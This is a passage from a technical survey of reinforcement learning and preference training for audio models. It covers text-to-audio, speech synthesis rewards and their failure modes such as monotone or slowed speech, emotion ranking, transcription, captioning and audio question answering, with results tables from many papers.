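where k sets the amount of randomness. Without k, this is an ordinary deterministic step. The term with n̂ removes some of the old noise to make room for the new, so that with small steps the model still produces the same range of clips overall. Li and colleagues set k to 0.7 · √(t / (1 − t)). Halfway through a run of 25 steps, the added noise therefore has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √0.04 = 0.14.

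Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution with a known centre and spread, so its probability is easy to calculate. GRPO can then proceed as usual, using groups of 24 clips and making every step that led to an above-average clip more likely.

### A yes-or-no question as the reward

Resonate's reward comes from AQAScore, the method of Kuan and colleagues. An audio-language model hears the clip and answers whether it contains the sounds in the description. Instead of using the answer itself, the method takes the probabilities of the two possible answers:

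score = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. Clips that would all receive a plain "yes" can therefore get different scores.

With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AQAScore's Spearman correlations with human relevance ratings were 0.56 and 0.59 on the two collections, compared with 0.43 and 0.48 for the best CLAP checkpoint. Asking the same model for a numerical rating gave a correlation of 0.40 on both. But with one version of Audio Flamingo 3, AQAScore did worse than the best CLAP checkpoint on both collections.

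Li and colleagues trained Resonate with this reward for 1,000 steps and compared the result with DPO and with imitation of a captioned dataset. For testing, they used a newer Qwen model than the one that supplied the reward, and a CLAP model from a different developer.

| Training after the initial stage | Predicted quality | CLAP score | AQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.92 | 0.458 | 0.651 |
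| DPO | 5.92 | 0.462 | 0.676 |
| Imitation | 5.76 | 0.461 | 0.675 |
| GRPO, CLAP reward | 6.06 | 0.479 | 0.711 |
| GRPO, AQAScore reward | 6.06 | 0.476 | 0.737 |

Ten audio experts also rated ten clips from each of several models. Their ratings rose from 3.44 to 3.86 for quality and from 3.37 to 3.83 for relevance after the starting model was trained with GRPO on AQAScore. Unlike the TangoFlux test, this test included the model before reinforcement learning, so it measures what the training added. The size of the gain is uncertain because the experts rated only ten clips per model.

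Each version scored best on the metric used as its reward, and predicted quality was the same for both. Using CLAP as the reward produced 70% of the gain in AQAScore, so most of the improvement did not depend on the yes-or-no question. The experts did not compare the two versions.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested more rewards on TangoFlux in *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation*. They first fine-tuned the model on an internal collection of recordings with richer captions written by a language model, then applied GRPO.

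| Model | Fréchet distance | Label divergence | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | 181.5 | 2.14 | 0.326 |
| Fine-tuned on richer captions | 161.9 | 1.03 | 0.546 |
| + GRPO, CLAP reward | 171.8 | 1.06 | 0.565 |
| + GRPO, Fréchet reward | 157.7 | 1.09 | 0.553 |
| + GRPO, label-divergence reward | 167.5 | 1.02 | 0.559 |
| + GRPO, all three rewards | 158.8 | 1.01 | 0.567 |

Fine-tuning produced 91% of the total rise in CLAP score and nearly all of the fall in label divergence. Some of this improvement may come from training on the internal recordings rather than from the captions. The further gains from GRPO are small compared with the reported margins, about 0.03 for the CLAP scores.

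The single-reward rows show the risk of judging a model by the score used to train it. When CLAP was the only reward, the CLAP score rose but both other measures got worse. Combining the rewards avoided this trade-off, but all three measures in the table were then training targets, which left no independent metric. Gu and colleagues did not run a listening test.

### GRPO against DPO

Only Li and colleagues compared GRPO directly with DPO, and GRPO did clearly better on every automatic measure. DPO raised AQAScore by 0.025 and GRPO by 0.086. But the experts did not hear the DPO version, and Li and colleagues report only one DPO run, at β = 100. They describe DPO as an offline method, in which the policy does not generate new clips as it learns. Hung and colleagues had already found that DPO on fixed pairs soon stops improving and that new pairs in each round help, so part of GRPO's lead may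 come from fresh clips and not from its loss. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give both methods the same reward and the same number of newly generated clips, then have listeners compare the results.

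## Reinforcement learning from automatic scores in speech synthesis

The usual automatic rewards in speech synthesis are WER and SIM. Shin and colleagues observe that most GRPO work on speech relies on them and largely leaves out intonation and phrasing. Much of the evidence therefore concerns how training on these two scores affects delivery.

### One training step

Cai and colleagues trained Audio8-TTS on WER and SIM before they added a reward for natural delivery. A training step starts with a text and a short voice sample. The policy generates several readings of the text in that voice, and a decoder turns the codes of each reading into sound. A recogniser transcribes the readings, and a speaker encoder measures how closely each one matches the voice sample. The two results then form a single reward:

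reward = 0.7 · clip(1 − WER/2) + 0.3 · clip(SIM/0.85)

Here clip( ) limits a value to the range from 0 to 1, and WER is a fraction, so a WER of 2% is written as 0.02. GRPO then makes the codes in above-average readings more probable. The recogniser and the speaker encoder stay frozen.

The formula can prefer the less accurate of two readings:

| Reading | WER | SIM | Points for accuracy | Points for voice | Reward |
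|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 0.70 | 0.693 | 0.247 | 0.940 |
| B | 10% | 0.80 | 0.665 | 0.282 | 0.947 |

Reading B scores higher despite having five times as many errors. Accuracy has the larger weight, but dividing WER by 2 reduces its effect, so one percentage point of WER counts for about as much as 0.01 of SIM. A wrong word also lowers the score more in a shorter text. In a ten-word sentence, it has the same effect as a 0.10 drop in SIM, which is probably more than the usual difference between two readings in the same voice. In a hundred-word passage, the effect is equal to a drop of only 0.01, which a slightly closer voice can offset.

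Other developers have designed rewards that prevent this trade. In *AuK Technical Report* (2026), SIM counts only among readings in which the recogniser finds no errors. *StepAudio 3 Gen Technical Report* (2026) multiplies a score for how well the clip follows the instructions by exp(−3 · error rate), and sets the reward to zero if the error rate exceeds 50%. Under this rule, a clip with a 10% error rate needs an instruction score 27% higher to tie with a clip that has a 2% error rate.

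*JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (2026) reports that late in training the recognition reward fluctuated and became less informative, while SIM still gave useful feedback. This is expected, because when nearly every reading in a group is free of errors, only SIM can distinguish between them.

### Slow speech and flat intonation

*Seed-TTS* (2024), a family of speech synthesisers from ByteDance, is an early example of this approach. *GROW* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Seed-TTS* compared REINFORCE, PPO and DPO with rewards for recognition, voice similarity and emotion. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the noticeable gains were mainly in word error rate (WER). The Seed-TTS test set has since become a standard benchmark. It has 1,088 English items, 2,020 Chinese items and 400 hard Chinese items that include tongue twisters and repeated words.

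A lower WER can come from speech that is easier to transcribe but no more pleasant to hear. *CosyVoice 2* (2024) compares a synthesiser before and after fine-tuning on one speaker's recordings. The original version spoke more slowly than both the fine-tuned version and the real speaker, which made its speech easier for the recogniser to transcribe. Fine-tuning improved voice similarity and predicted quality but could also raise WER. A policy trained to lower WER can therefore score better by speaking slowly and over-articulating, even if listeners would prefer a normal pace.

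Shin and colleagues found a different side effect in the Korean GRPO model that listeners had ranked far below its starting point. Their reward was a weighted harmonic mean of two scores between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (0.6/U_text + 0.4/U_likelihood)

U_text falls as the character error rate rises, and U_likelihood rises with the likelihood of the output. Their harmonic mean stays low if either is low, so high likelihood cannot make up for many character errors. After training, the model varied its pitch less. The recogniser's scores did not penalise this because it can transcribe monotone speech accurately.

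The likelihood term may even have encouraged the monotone. Shin and colleagues describe it in one place as the likelihood of the generated tokens and in another as a score from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser. If it was the former, the reward directly favoured predictable readings. They did not test a reward based on transcription errors alone, which would have shown whether the likelihood term contributed to the monotone.

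Adding SIM to the reward raised SIM, but the character error rate also rose from 2.2% to 42.6%, because the model often spoke the text and then failed to stop. It still scored 125 Elo points higher than the accurate but monotonous model, which implies that it would win about two in three comparisons. The listeners were judging pitch and flow, and the gap is uncertain because each system received so few votes.

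Shin and colleagues propose DPO training on small batches of human preference pairs as a remedy. This avoided the collapse but did not clearly improve on the starting model.

### Rewards for delivery

Cai and colleagues kept the automatic reward and added a score for delivery from a model they had trained to reproduce listeners' ranking of synthesisers. The model compares each clip with a recording of a person reading the same sentence, using features from a frozen speech network as well as pitch, loudness and voicing.

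To keep this model from simply recognising each synthesiser by its sound, the researchers made extra versions of the training clips, shortening the pauses step by step until none remained. They trained the model to lower its score at each step and to give all the synthesisers similar scores once the pauses were gone, because any remaining difference might reflect a synthesiser's characteristic sound. The model scored clips from the two synthesisers held back from training in line with their places in the listeners' ranking.

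The final training stage standardises the delivery score and the WER-SIM reward within each group and adds them with equal weight. The duration penalty applies to clips more than 35% longer than the human recording. On a fixed test set, speech length stayed within 6% of its initial value.

| Measure | After imitation | After GRPO on WER and SIM | After GRPO with the delivery score |
|---|---|---|---|
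| Error rate, nine main languages | 5.41% | 5.01% | 4.86% |
| SIM, nine main languages | 0.639 | 0.643 | 0.661 |
| Error rate, 13 other languages | 22.36% | 22.53% | 20.77% |
| SIM, 13 other languages | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.679 |

In a blind listening study, the first two versions received similar Elo ratings and the third a substantially higher one. Training on WER and SIM reduced errors in the main languages but did not make the speech sound noticeably better to listeners. The delivery score probably contributed to the gain in the last stage, but that stage also gave the model more training. A version trained for equally long on WER and SIM alone would have shown how much of the gain came from the extra training.

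Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the delivery score needs a human recording of every training sentence, and that the shortened pauses teach it about timing but not about pitch or loudness. They also point out that this kind of training can make a model's existing speech patterns more or less common but cannot teach it patterns it never produces.

Li, Silas and colleagues (2026), in *EmphTTS*, respond directly to the collapse that Shin and colleagues reported. They reward emphasis on particular words, which WER cannot measure, since "She left on Tuesday" has the same transcript whichever word carries the stress. Their flow-based synthesiser needs to know how long a clip will be before it generates the sound, and a separate network predicts this length. They applied GRPO only to that network. It proposed 16 lengths for each sentence, the frozen synthesiser produced a clip of each length,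 and the reward was

reward = −3 · WER + SIM + emphasis accuracy

where emphasis accuracy is how well another network could tell the emphasised words from the rest.

Li and colleagues tested the model with a different emphasis detector, which scores clips from 0 to 1. The score rose from 0.67 before GRPO to 0.75 after it. A version that had no length predictor and spoke about 10% more slowly scored 0.71. When asked which clip had better emphasis, listeners chose the GRPO version in 44% of comparisons and its predecessor in 30%. They also preferred the GRPO version to the slower version, by 42% to 32%. Ratings of how human the speech sounded did not change.

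These results show that a reward aimed at emphasis can improve emphasis, but they are weaker evidence that such a reward would have prevented the flattening in the Korean model. The policy in EmphTTS controls only the length of each clip, so it cannot directly flatten the pitch, whereas a token model controls pitch and length together. The comparison also lacks a version trained with GRPO but without the emphasis reward.

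### Passing gradients through the reward

GRPO reinforces every code in a good reading, including those that didn't contribute to its success, and the system must decode each reading before scoring it. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) presents DiffRO, which avoids both problems.

DiffRO uses a recogniser that reads audio tokens directly, so no decoding is necessary. The reward is the log-probability that the recogniser assigns to the intended text:

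reward = log P(text | audio tokens)

Choosing a single code normally blocks gradients because the choice is discrete, but DiffRO avoids this problem with Gumbel-Softmax. In the version that *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system* (2025) describes, the model still picks one code at random, in proportion to its probabilities, but the gradient calculation treats the choice as a smooth mixture of all the codes. The gradient can then pass from the recogniser back through each token to the synthesiser, and it indicates which codes would have made the text easier to recognise at that point.

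Gao and colleagues compared DiffRO with DPO on a version of CosyVoice 2 that they had fine-tuned on five Mandarin speakers. The table gives error rates on the Seed-TTS test set.

| Model | Chinese | English | Hard Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned CosyVoice 2 | 1.50% | 4.26% | 7.90% |
| + DPO | 1.27% | 3.28% | 6.74% |
| + DiffRO | 1.09% | 2.57% | 5.83% |

DiffRO did better on all three sets, but it optimised recognition alone, while the researchers chose the DPO pairs by both WER and SIM. *CosyVoice 2* reports a similar pattern for a single speaker, except that DPO worsened results on the hard sentences and a differentiable recognition reward did not. Neither comparison includes GRPO, so they do not show whether passing gradients through the reward works better than sampling with the same reward.

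DiffRO scores tokens rather than finished audio, so its reward can change without much change in the sound. Gao and colleagues trained the model to produce poor speech, with a predicted MOS of 2. The score calculated from the tokens fell from 3.82 to 2.20, but the score from a separate quality predictor applied to the finished audio fell only from 3.84 to 3.77. The later stages of the synthesiser, trained on clean recordings, removed most of the noise specified by the tokens.

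DiffRO was also used to make speech more emotional, and a classifier recognised the intended emotion more often afterwards. For sad Chinese speech, its accuracy rose from 52% to 76%. However, the same classifier had labelled the reward model's training data, so a speech model that learned to match the classifier's biases would also have scored well.

*CosyVoice 3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning reduced errors in the successor system by 12% to 35%. Figures that Wang and colleagues collected show that speaker similarity (SIM) fell slightly for both model sizes on all three parts of the Seed-TTS test. For the larger model, English WER fell from 2.21% to 1.45%, while SIM fell from 0.720 to 0.695. *RRPO* (2025) argues that DiffRO's efficiency also makes it vulnerable to reward hacking, since the gradient leads the policy straight to the reward model's errors. It addresses this by making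 the reward model more robust before training begins.

### Training flow-based synthesisers

CosyVoice 3 has a language model that chooses speech tokens and a flow model that turns them into sound. Wang and colleagues applied GRPO to the flow model alone, adding noise at some of its steps, as in Resonate. They also trained F5-TTS, which generates speech from text with a flow model and no language model.

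The reward is a weighted sum of recognition accuracy, SIM and the score from DNSMOS, a network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording's quality. The researchers divide each score by its standard deviation across the batch so that the one that varies most doesn't dominate the sum regardless of its intended weight. Recognition accuracy and SIM each have a weight of 1. DNSMOS has a weight of 0.4 because a higher weight slowed the improvement in SIM.

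| Model | Chinese error rate | English error rate | Chinese SIM, encoder used as reward | Chinese SIM, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice 3, before | 1.20% | 2.42% | 0.830 | 0.777 |
| CosyVoice 3, after | 1.26% | 2.49% | 0.859 | 0.804 |
| F5-TTS, before | 1.81% | 1.88% | 0.796 | 0.760 |
| F5-TTS, after | 1.55% | 1.73% | 0.827 | 0.777 |

The flow model in CosyVoice 3 could not reduce the errors because the language model had already fixed the words. In F5-TTS, where the flow model controls both words and voice, both improved. SIM for CosyVoice 3 rose nearly as much with the separate encoder (0.027) as with the one used in training (0.029), which suggests the voices really became more similar. Ten native speakers of each language compared 30 clips per language from before and after training, and preferred the trained models overall and for voice similarity.

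GROW, the method of Yang and colleagues, needs no added noise. It keeps the ordinary training loss of a flow model and gives each generated clip k a weight w_k:

loss = sum of w_k · ‖v − v_k‖² + β · sum of ‖v − v_ref‖²

In this formula, v is the direction the policy predicts from a noisy version of the clip, v_k is the correct direction for that clip, and v_ref is the reference model's prediction. The weight is the sum of the clip's WER and SIM rewards, each standardised within a group of eight. It is positive for clips that do better than average, which the model learns to reproduce, and negative for clips that do worse, which the model learns to avoid.

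An older approach weights each clip by the exponential of its reward, which is always positive. With rewards of 0.98 and 0.97, the weights would be 2.66 and 2.64, and the model would learn to imitate both clips almost equally. Standardising the same rewards gives weights of +1 and −1. In the experiments, exponential weights lowered average WER by at most 0.199 points and did not improve SIM.

GROW lowered average WER by 0.458 points, from 2.016% to 1.558%, while a GRPO version of the same synthesiser lowered it by 0.269 points. GROW also raised SIM by 0.039, compared with 0.030 for GRPO. Most of GROW's advantage in WER came from LibriSpeech, one of the three test sets. On the English Seed-TTS items, GRPO had a slightly lower WER, 1.73% against 1.76%.

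Yang and colleagues built the GRPO baseline themselves, and another team might have tuned it differently. The researchers used the same recogniser and speaker encoder to compute the rewards and to evaluate the finished models. UTMOS, which was not part of the reward, rose by 0.02 for GROW and fell by 0.04 for GRPO, both tiny changes. The experiment included no listening test, so it is good evidence about how efficiently each method raises its reward, but not about which one sounds better.

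### Evidence from developers' technical reports

Developers use these methods at scale in finished products. *TTS-1 Technical Report* (2025), from Inworld, describes two synthesisers trained with GRPO on an equal mix of WER, SIM and DNSMOS. In early experiments on the smaller model, training on each score alone improved that score, and training on the mixture improved all three. On English texts, the fully trained smaller and larger models had WERs of 6.3% and 5.1%, compared with 7.9% and 6.9% for versions trained only by imitation.

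Those reductions may not come entirely from reinforcement learning, because the full process appears to include further training on style instructions such as "whispering". Inworld also had about 20 people compare its models with three commercial rivals. The larger model won 59% to 61% of the votes against each rival, but each pairing had only 28 to 46 votes, too few to rule out an even split. The test did not include the versions trained only by imitation, so it provides no evidence about the effect of GRPO.

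StepFun's StepAudio 3 Gen generates speech, music and sound effects. Its reward includes an instruction score, for which one model describes the generated clip in writing and another rates from 0 to 100 how well the description matches the request, averaged over four attempts. Developers can therefore reward qualities such as age, mood or accent without a separate classifier for each. However, this score reflects only what the description mentions, and a caption such as "a calm young woman" might fit both a lively reading and a flat one.

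In 500 comparisons of how human the speech sounded, listeners chose StepAudio 3 Gen over five commercial systems 82% of the time. Reinforcement learning could explain this large margin, but so could the system's new tokeniser, new architecture, extensive pretraining or 1,500 hours of speech selected for natural conversation. The listeners did not hear the model from before reinforcement learning, so the comparisons do not show how much that training contributed.

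*SwanVoice* (2026) states that its rewards target pronunciation and voice similarity, not expressiveness. Any improvement in expressiveness would therefore have to come from elsewhere in the system.

### Remedies for reward hacking

GROW provides the best test of keeping a policy near its reference model. Its loss replaces the KL penalty with a term based on the difference between the two models' predictions, and Yang and colleagues varied only the strength of that term, β.

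| β | Reduction in WER (percentage points) | Change in SIM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.134 | −0.003 |
| 0.025 | 0.458 | +0.039 |
| 0.1 | 0.360 | +0.020 |
| 1 | 0.068 | +0.004 |

A light penalty worked much better than none, and a heavy one left the model almost unchanged. GROW may need this penalty more than most methods, because a negative weight rewards the model for ever larger errors on bad clips. The scores in the table also come from the same models that supplied the reward. They show that the penalty made training more stable, but a stable policy could still learn to speak in a monotone if that raised its reward.

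Adding a reward helps only if it measures the quality that would otherwise suffer. Wang and colleagues found that training on a single reward often worsened other measures, so they combined three. In GROW, training on WER alone left SIM unchanged, while training on both improved both. But adding SIM caused a new failure in the Korean model and did not restore its intonation. A speaker encoder identifies who is speaking, and a person's voice remains recognisable in a monotone. The delivery score from Cai and colleagues comes closer to measuring the missing quality because it reflects listeners' choices, but it introduced its own shortcut and needed the duration penalty.

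Scoring models kept out of training can show when a policy has overfitted to the one used as its reward. The separate speaker encoder in FlowTTS-GRPO and the second emphasis detector in EmphTTS both supported the original results. But a second speech recogniser would not have revealed that the Korean speech was monotonous, because it would have transcribed that speech as easily as the first did.

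Listening tests revealed two problems that the automatic measures missed. The Korean model with the fewest errors sounded worst, and the WER-SIM stage of Audio8-TTS made little difference to listeners. The tests revealed these problems because they included the model from before reinforcement learning. A comparison with rival products, like those for Inworld's models and StepAudio 3 Gen, would not have detected either one. Listening tests do not prevent reward hacking, but developers can use them to decide when to stop training, as Cideron and colleagues did with MusicRL.

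## Preference training for emotion recognition, transcription and audio question answering

Models that interpret audio produce a label, a transcript or an answer instead of sound. Many of these outputs have a known correct version, so developers can reward a model for matching it without collecting preferences. Others, such as a description of a street scene, can be good in many ways, so people have to judge them. Papers often use the same algorithms in both cases, although training on correct answers is not preference learning.

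### Ranking clips by emotion

Emotion researchers were training models to rank audio clips by emotions such as anger long before RLHF. Ranking is enough for a call centre that wants to review its angriest calls, because the exact anger score of each call matters little. Broukhim and colleagues found that preference work on audio before 2021 centred on emotion recognition and typically used ranking support vector machines.

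A ranking support vector machine describes each clip by a list of measurements, such as average pitch and loudness, and adds them up with learned weights to get a score s. For every pair in which clip a conveys more of the emotion than clip b, the loss is

max(0, 1 − (s_a − s_b))

plus a penalty on large weights. A pair stops contributing once clip a leads by at least 1. RankNet replaces the weighted sum with a neural network and the loss with −log σ(s_a − s_b), which is exactly the loss that developers now use to fit Bradley-Terry reward models. With a lead of 0.4, the two losses are 0.60 and 0.51. With a lead of 1.5, they are 0 and 0.20, so RankNet continues to push the scores apart.

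Few emotion datasets contain direct comparisons, so researchers usually made pairs from ratings, treating the higher-rated clip as preferred. A thousand rated clips give 499,500 possible pairs, but no more information than the ratings themselves. Broukhim and colleagues note that converted ratings tend to be a weaker signal than direct comparisons. They make an exception for ratings of emotion given continuously while a recording plays, because annotators then judge each moment against the one before. Filtering the pairs by agreement or rating margin, as described earlier, removes some of the noise.

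In *Practical Considerations on the Use of Preference Learning for Ranking Emotional Speech* (Lotfian and Busso, 2016), a well-tuned ranker retrieved clips of spontaneous speech by arousal and valence more accurately than either a regression model or a two-class classifier. Parthasarathy, Lotfian and Busso (2017) then improved on ranking support vector machines by using RankNet.

Part of the advantage may come from cancelling out differences between speakers. A model can give a naturally loud person a high score for excitement even when they are calm. If both clips in a pair come from that person, the effect of their usual loudness cancels when the model subtracts one score from the other. *Speaker-Sensitive Emotion Recognition via Ranking* (Cao, Verma and Nenkova, 2015) used this by ranking each speaker's clips separately. Its rankers beat ordinary classifiers on two collections of acted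 speech and picked out emotional clips more precisely in a collection of spontaneous speech.

The same cancellation should help when a model moves to a new dataset, where the microphones or the raters' use of the scale may shift every score by a similar amount. It cannot help if raters in the two datasets differ on which kinds of clips are more emotional. A ranker also can't be used to determine whether the call centre's top-ranked call is actually angry, because some call ranks first even in a calm week.

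### Rewards for transcripts and translations

Training a recogniser with word error rate (WER) as the reward is learning from correct answers, because a transcript can be checked against the words that were spoken. Ordinary training also uses the correct transcript, but the model learns to predict each word from the correct words before it. In use, the model predicts each word from its own earlier output, including any errors. Reinforcement learning scores complete transcripts that the model produced in this way.

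*Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition* (Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues, 2025) trains a speech recogniser using simple rules as rewards. The transcripts contained fewer invented words, and word error rate (WER) fell by up to 18.4% relative to its starting value, a reduction that would take a WER of 10% to about 8.2%.

WER treats all words alike, which is a particular problem for people whose speech is hard to recognise. If someone says "I need my meds now", the transcripts "I need my meds" and "I need my beds now" each contain one error in five words, but only the first would get the speaker the right help. Nagpal, Venugopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Speech Recognition with LLMs Adapted to Disordered Speech Using Reinforcement Learning*, therefore rewarded a language model for preserving the meaning as well as the words. This adapted the model to disordered speech substantially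 better than supervised fine-tuning did, although the result was no better than existing recognisers. The meaning reward gives credit to inexact transcripts that keep the meaning, but it still requires a correct transcript for reference, and no listener compares two outputs.

Translation leaves more room for preference because a sentence has many good translations. In *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*, Zhou, Liu and Cao (2025) had Whisper and SeamlessM4T translate the same speech into English. A native speaker of the source language listened and chose the better translation. To get more from each choice, the researchers applied it to each model's five most probable translations, which usually differ little in quality.

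Their loss scores each translation separately, like the UNO method for speech synthesis, and gives less weight to labels extended from a human choice. If one model lost most of the comparisons, the researchers also gave it some of the other model's winning translations as good examples. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and training | German | French | Chinese |
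|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper, before | 34.6 | 32.2 | 18.4 |
| Whisper, 400 human choices | 36.9 | 33.5 | 22.9 |
| Whisper, 400 GPT-4 choices | 36.5 | 33.0 | 22.5 |
| SeamlessM4T, before | 37.1 | 33.7 | 23.0 |
| SeamlessM4T, 400 human choices | 40.6 | 37.2 | 27.1 |
| SeamlessM4T, 400 GPT-4 choices | 40.2 | 36.6 | 26.7 |

Human choices led by 0.4 to 0.6 points in every case, a small margin compared with the total improvement. GPT-4 had no access to the audio. It chose using the correct source text and a reference translation, so its choices were closer to grading against a reference than to expressing a preference. Whisper's gains may also come partly from imitating SeamlessM4T, the stronger model. Imitation is a weaker explanation for SeamlessM4T's own gains, which were larger than Whisper's in German and French and only slightly smaller in Chinese.

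### Captions chosen by listeners

Zhou and colleagues used the same method for audio captioning, where a model describes a recording in a sentence. Two listeners made 400 choices between captions from Pengi and Qwen-Audio, and preferred Pengi's 41% of the time.

The automatic measures compare a caption with captions that people wrote for the same recording. CIDEr scores are higher when the captions share phrases, especially distinctive ones, and SPICE compares the objects and relations mentioned.

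| Model and training | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Pengi, before | 0.416 | 0.126 |
| Pengi, 100 choices | 0.435 | 0.130 |
| Pengi, 400 choices | 0.448 | 0.133 |
| Qwen-Audio, before | 0.441 | 0.136 |
| Qwen-Audio, 100 choices | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| Qwen-Audio, 400 choices | 0.473 | 0.141 |

The first 100 choices produced more than half of the gain in CIDEr. Extending each choice to similar captions greatly improved Qwen-Audio's CIDEr score, which reached only 0.447 without it. In a comparison of 200 captions from before and after training, people preferred the new ones 62.5% of the time for Pengi and 58.5% for Qwen-Audio.

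The annotators tended to prefer longer captions. Zhou and colleagues divided each caption's log-probability by its length to keep the models from just writing more, but they did not report the resulting caption lengths. In their published example, Pengi's caption changed from "People talk with cars driving by" to "People talk with drilling noise and busy traffic behind", which they interpret as a sign of better perception. The new caption is more informative if there was drilling, but a model that has learned to add detail will sometimes add sounds that are not there. The rise in CIDEr and SPICE is some evidence against this, since invented sounds would rarely appear in the human captions.

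Captioning models can also be trained without listeners. *UniAudio 2.0* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to describe audio in detail, with a text model scoring how consistent each description was with the final answer. The score can detect contradictions between the two, but not a sound that both got wrong, because the text model doesn't process the audio.

### Rewards checked against a known answer

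In audio question answering, the model answers a question about a clip, typically by picking one of several options. For GRPO, a program can give each answer a reward of 1 if it matches the key and 0 otherwise. If two answers in a group of eight are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

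R1-AQA was an early example of reinforcement learning for audio question answering. In *Reinforcement Learning Outperforms Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-Audio on roughly 40,000 questions from AVQA, a dataset originally written about videos. GRPO did better than supervised training on the same kind of data. Having the model write out its reasoning before answering brought no significant benefit.

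Most later work reports results on three benchmarks. MMAU test-mini has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about speech, sound and music. MMAR has 1,000 questions about recordings from real-world videos, many with several kinds of sound at once. MMSU has 5,000 questions about spoken language, including stress, emotion and speaker traits. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured scores of 65.6% on MMAU and 48.3% on MMAR for R1-AQA, compared with 59.6% and 30.0% for Qwen2-Audio.

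### Questions made from unlabelled recordings

Written questions are expensive, and a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording. In *Audio-R1*, Jeong, Ravanelli and colleagues (2026) automatically made four-option questions from about 24,000 recordings, with the correct answer known from how each question was constructed. In the identity task, the model hears a five-second clip and two others, and must say which of the two, if any, are exact copies of the first. In the inpainting task, the researchers silence the middle of a recording and the model picks the missing piece. In the ordering task, they cut a recording into three pieces and shuffle them, and the model restores the order.

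The reward is 1 for a correct answer plus 0.2 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. The table compares GRPO with supervised training on the same questions, starting from Qwen2.5-Omni. The last row averages the scores on MMAU, MMAR and MMAU-Pro, a larger benchmark related to MMAU.

| Test | Before | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 80.7% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
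| Inpainting | 75.0% | 86.1% | 96.4% |
| Ordering | 27.3% | 71.4% | 59.7% |
| Average of three benchmarks | 62.2% | 63.7% | 66.2% |

Supervised training taught the ordering task better but carried over less to other questions. Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective. Three GRPO runs with different random seeds varied by about 0.8 points on the benchmarks, so GRPO's 2.5-point lead is probably not due to chance. GRPO also raised the scores of three other base models on every benchmark, by 1.0 to 2.8 points.

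The identity task soon became so easy that every answer in most groups was correct, which left no signal from those groups, while the ordering task stayed hard to the end. The reward also does not depend on how the model reaches its answer. In one failure, the trained model derived the correct order, 2, 1, 3, but then chose the option 2, 3, 1.

The audio alone determines the answers, but a model may need only the spoken words to solve the tasks. In the ordering task, the model is prompted to transcribe each piece and look for questions followed by answers, or for sentences that continue from one piece to the next. In an inpainting example, the model was given audio containing "the signing of the Treaty of" and picked the piece containing "Versailles", which a text model could also do with a good transcript.

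### Rewards for written reasoning

Yu and colleagues add a reward for the quality of the reasoning. Before training, Gemini-3.1-Pro listens to each clip, sees the question and the correct answer, and writes a short list of criteria, or rubric. A criterion might ask whether the reasoning mentions a sound that is really in the clip. During training, Gemini reads the group of eight responses, proposes up to three new criteria based on how they differ, and marks every response on every criterion. The method drops criteria that all the responses pass or all fail, because these cannot separate good responses from bad, and keeps up to five of the rest for the next time the question appears. The total reward is

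0.9 · correct + 0.1 · format + 0.5 · rubric + 0.15 · (1 − length/256)

where "correct" and "format" are 0 or 1, "rubric" is the weighted share of criteria met, and length is in tokens. A wrong answer with perfect reasoning of 128 tokens gets 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.075 = 0.675. A correct answer that fails every criterion at the same length gets 1.075, so correctness still dominates.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Omni | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
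|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| GRPO on correct answers | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
| + fixed rubrics | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| + evolving rubrics | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| + length penalty | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Checking answers accounted for 10.0 of the 12.8 points gained on MMAU and about half of the gain on MMSU. Letting the rubrics evolve added a point on two benchmarks and nothing on the third. When Yu and colleagues replaced Gemini with GPT-audio-1.5, a weaker judge, the model scored lower than with plain GRPO, which uses no judge. Rubric scores are one model's assessment of another's reasoning, so unlike an answer key they can be wrong.

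Without the rubrics, the written reasoning shrank to almost nothing during training, but accuracy on MMAU still rose by ten points. Together with R1-AQA's result, this suggests that most of the gain from rewarding correct answers does not depend on written reasoning.

### Preference pairs made from right and wrong reasoning

*Long Listening Thoughts* (Kim, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines supervised training, DPO and GRPO. Specialised models first described each clip in detail, including its events, pitch and timbre, and when each sound occurs. A text model then used these descriptions to write correct reasoning, plausible but mistaken reasoning, and longer versions that check the first attempt, often with a phrase such as "Let me listen again".

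Supervised training came first and used 1.16 million correct examples. DPO then used 60,000 automatically built preference pairs. In each pair, the rejected response contains reasoning that leads to a wrong answer, while the chosen response is either correct from the start or begins with the same mistake and corrects it. The final stage, GRPO, used 8,000 AVQA questions and rewarded only correct answers.

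| Stage | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 71.5% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| After supervised training | 76.3% | 62.2% | 65.0% |
| After DPO | 78.2% | 63.7% | 66.0% |
| After GRPO | 78.7% | 64.9% | 65.3% |

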